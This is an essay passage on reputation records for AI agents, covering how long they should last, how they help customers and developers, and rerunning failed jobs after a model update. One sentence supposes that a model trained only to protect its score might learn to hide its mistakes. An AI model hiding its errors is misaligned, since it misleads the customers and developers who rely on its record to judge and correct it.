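The findings about dismissal and rehiring depend on human careers. An AI agent has no salary to lose, and none of these studies tests whether a bad record would make one more careful. Records could still improve AI agents' work by leading customers to choose better services and developers to repair faults. But a developer who trained a model only to protect its score might teach it to hide mistakes. A model version doesn't need a fresh start after seven years, so its record should last as long as anyone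 uses that version, though the owner and developer need a way to correct false entries that could cost them business.

Records may predict an AI agent's errors better than a person's as long as the model, instructions and tools stay the same. A fault in one copy is probably present in the others, so everyone else using that version can learn from one customer's report. After an update, the old record predicts errors much less well, so the developer should rerun the jobs that the old version got wrong and add the results to the record before customers rely on the new version.
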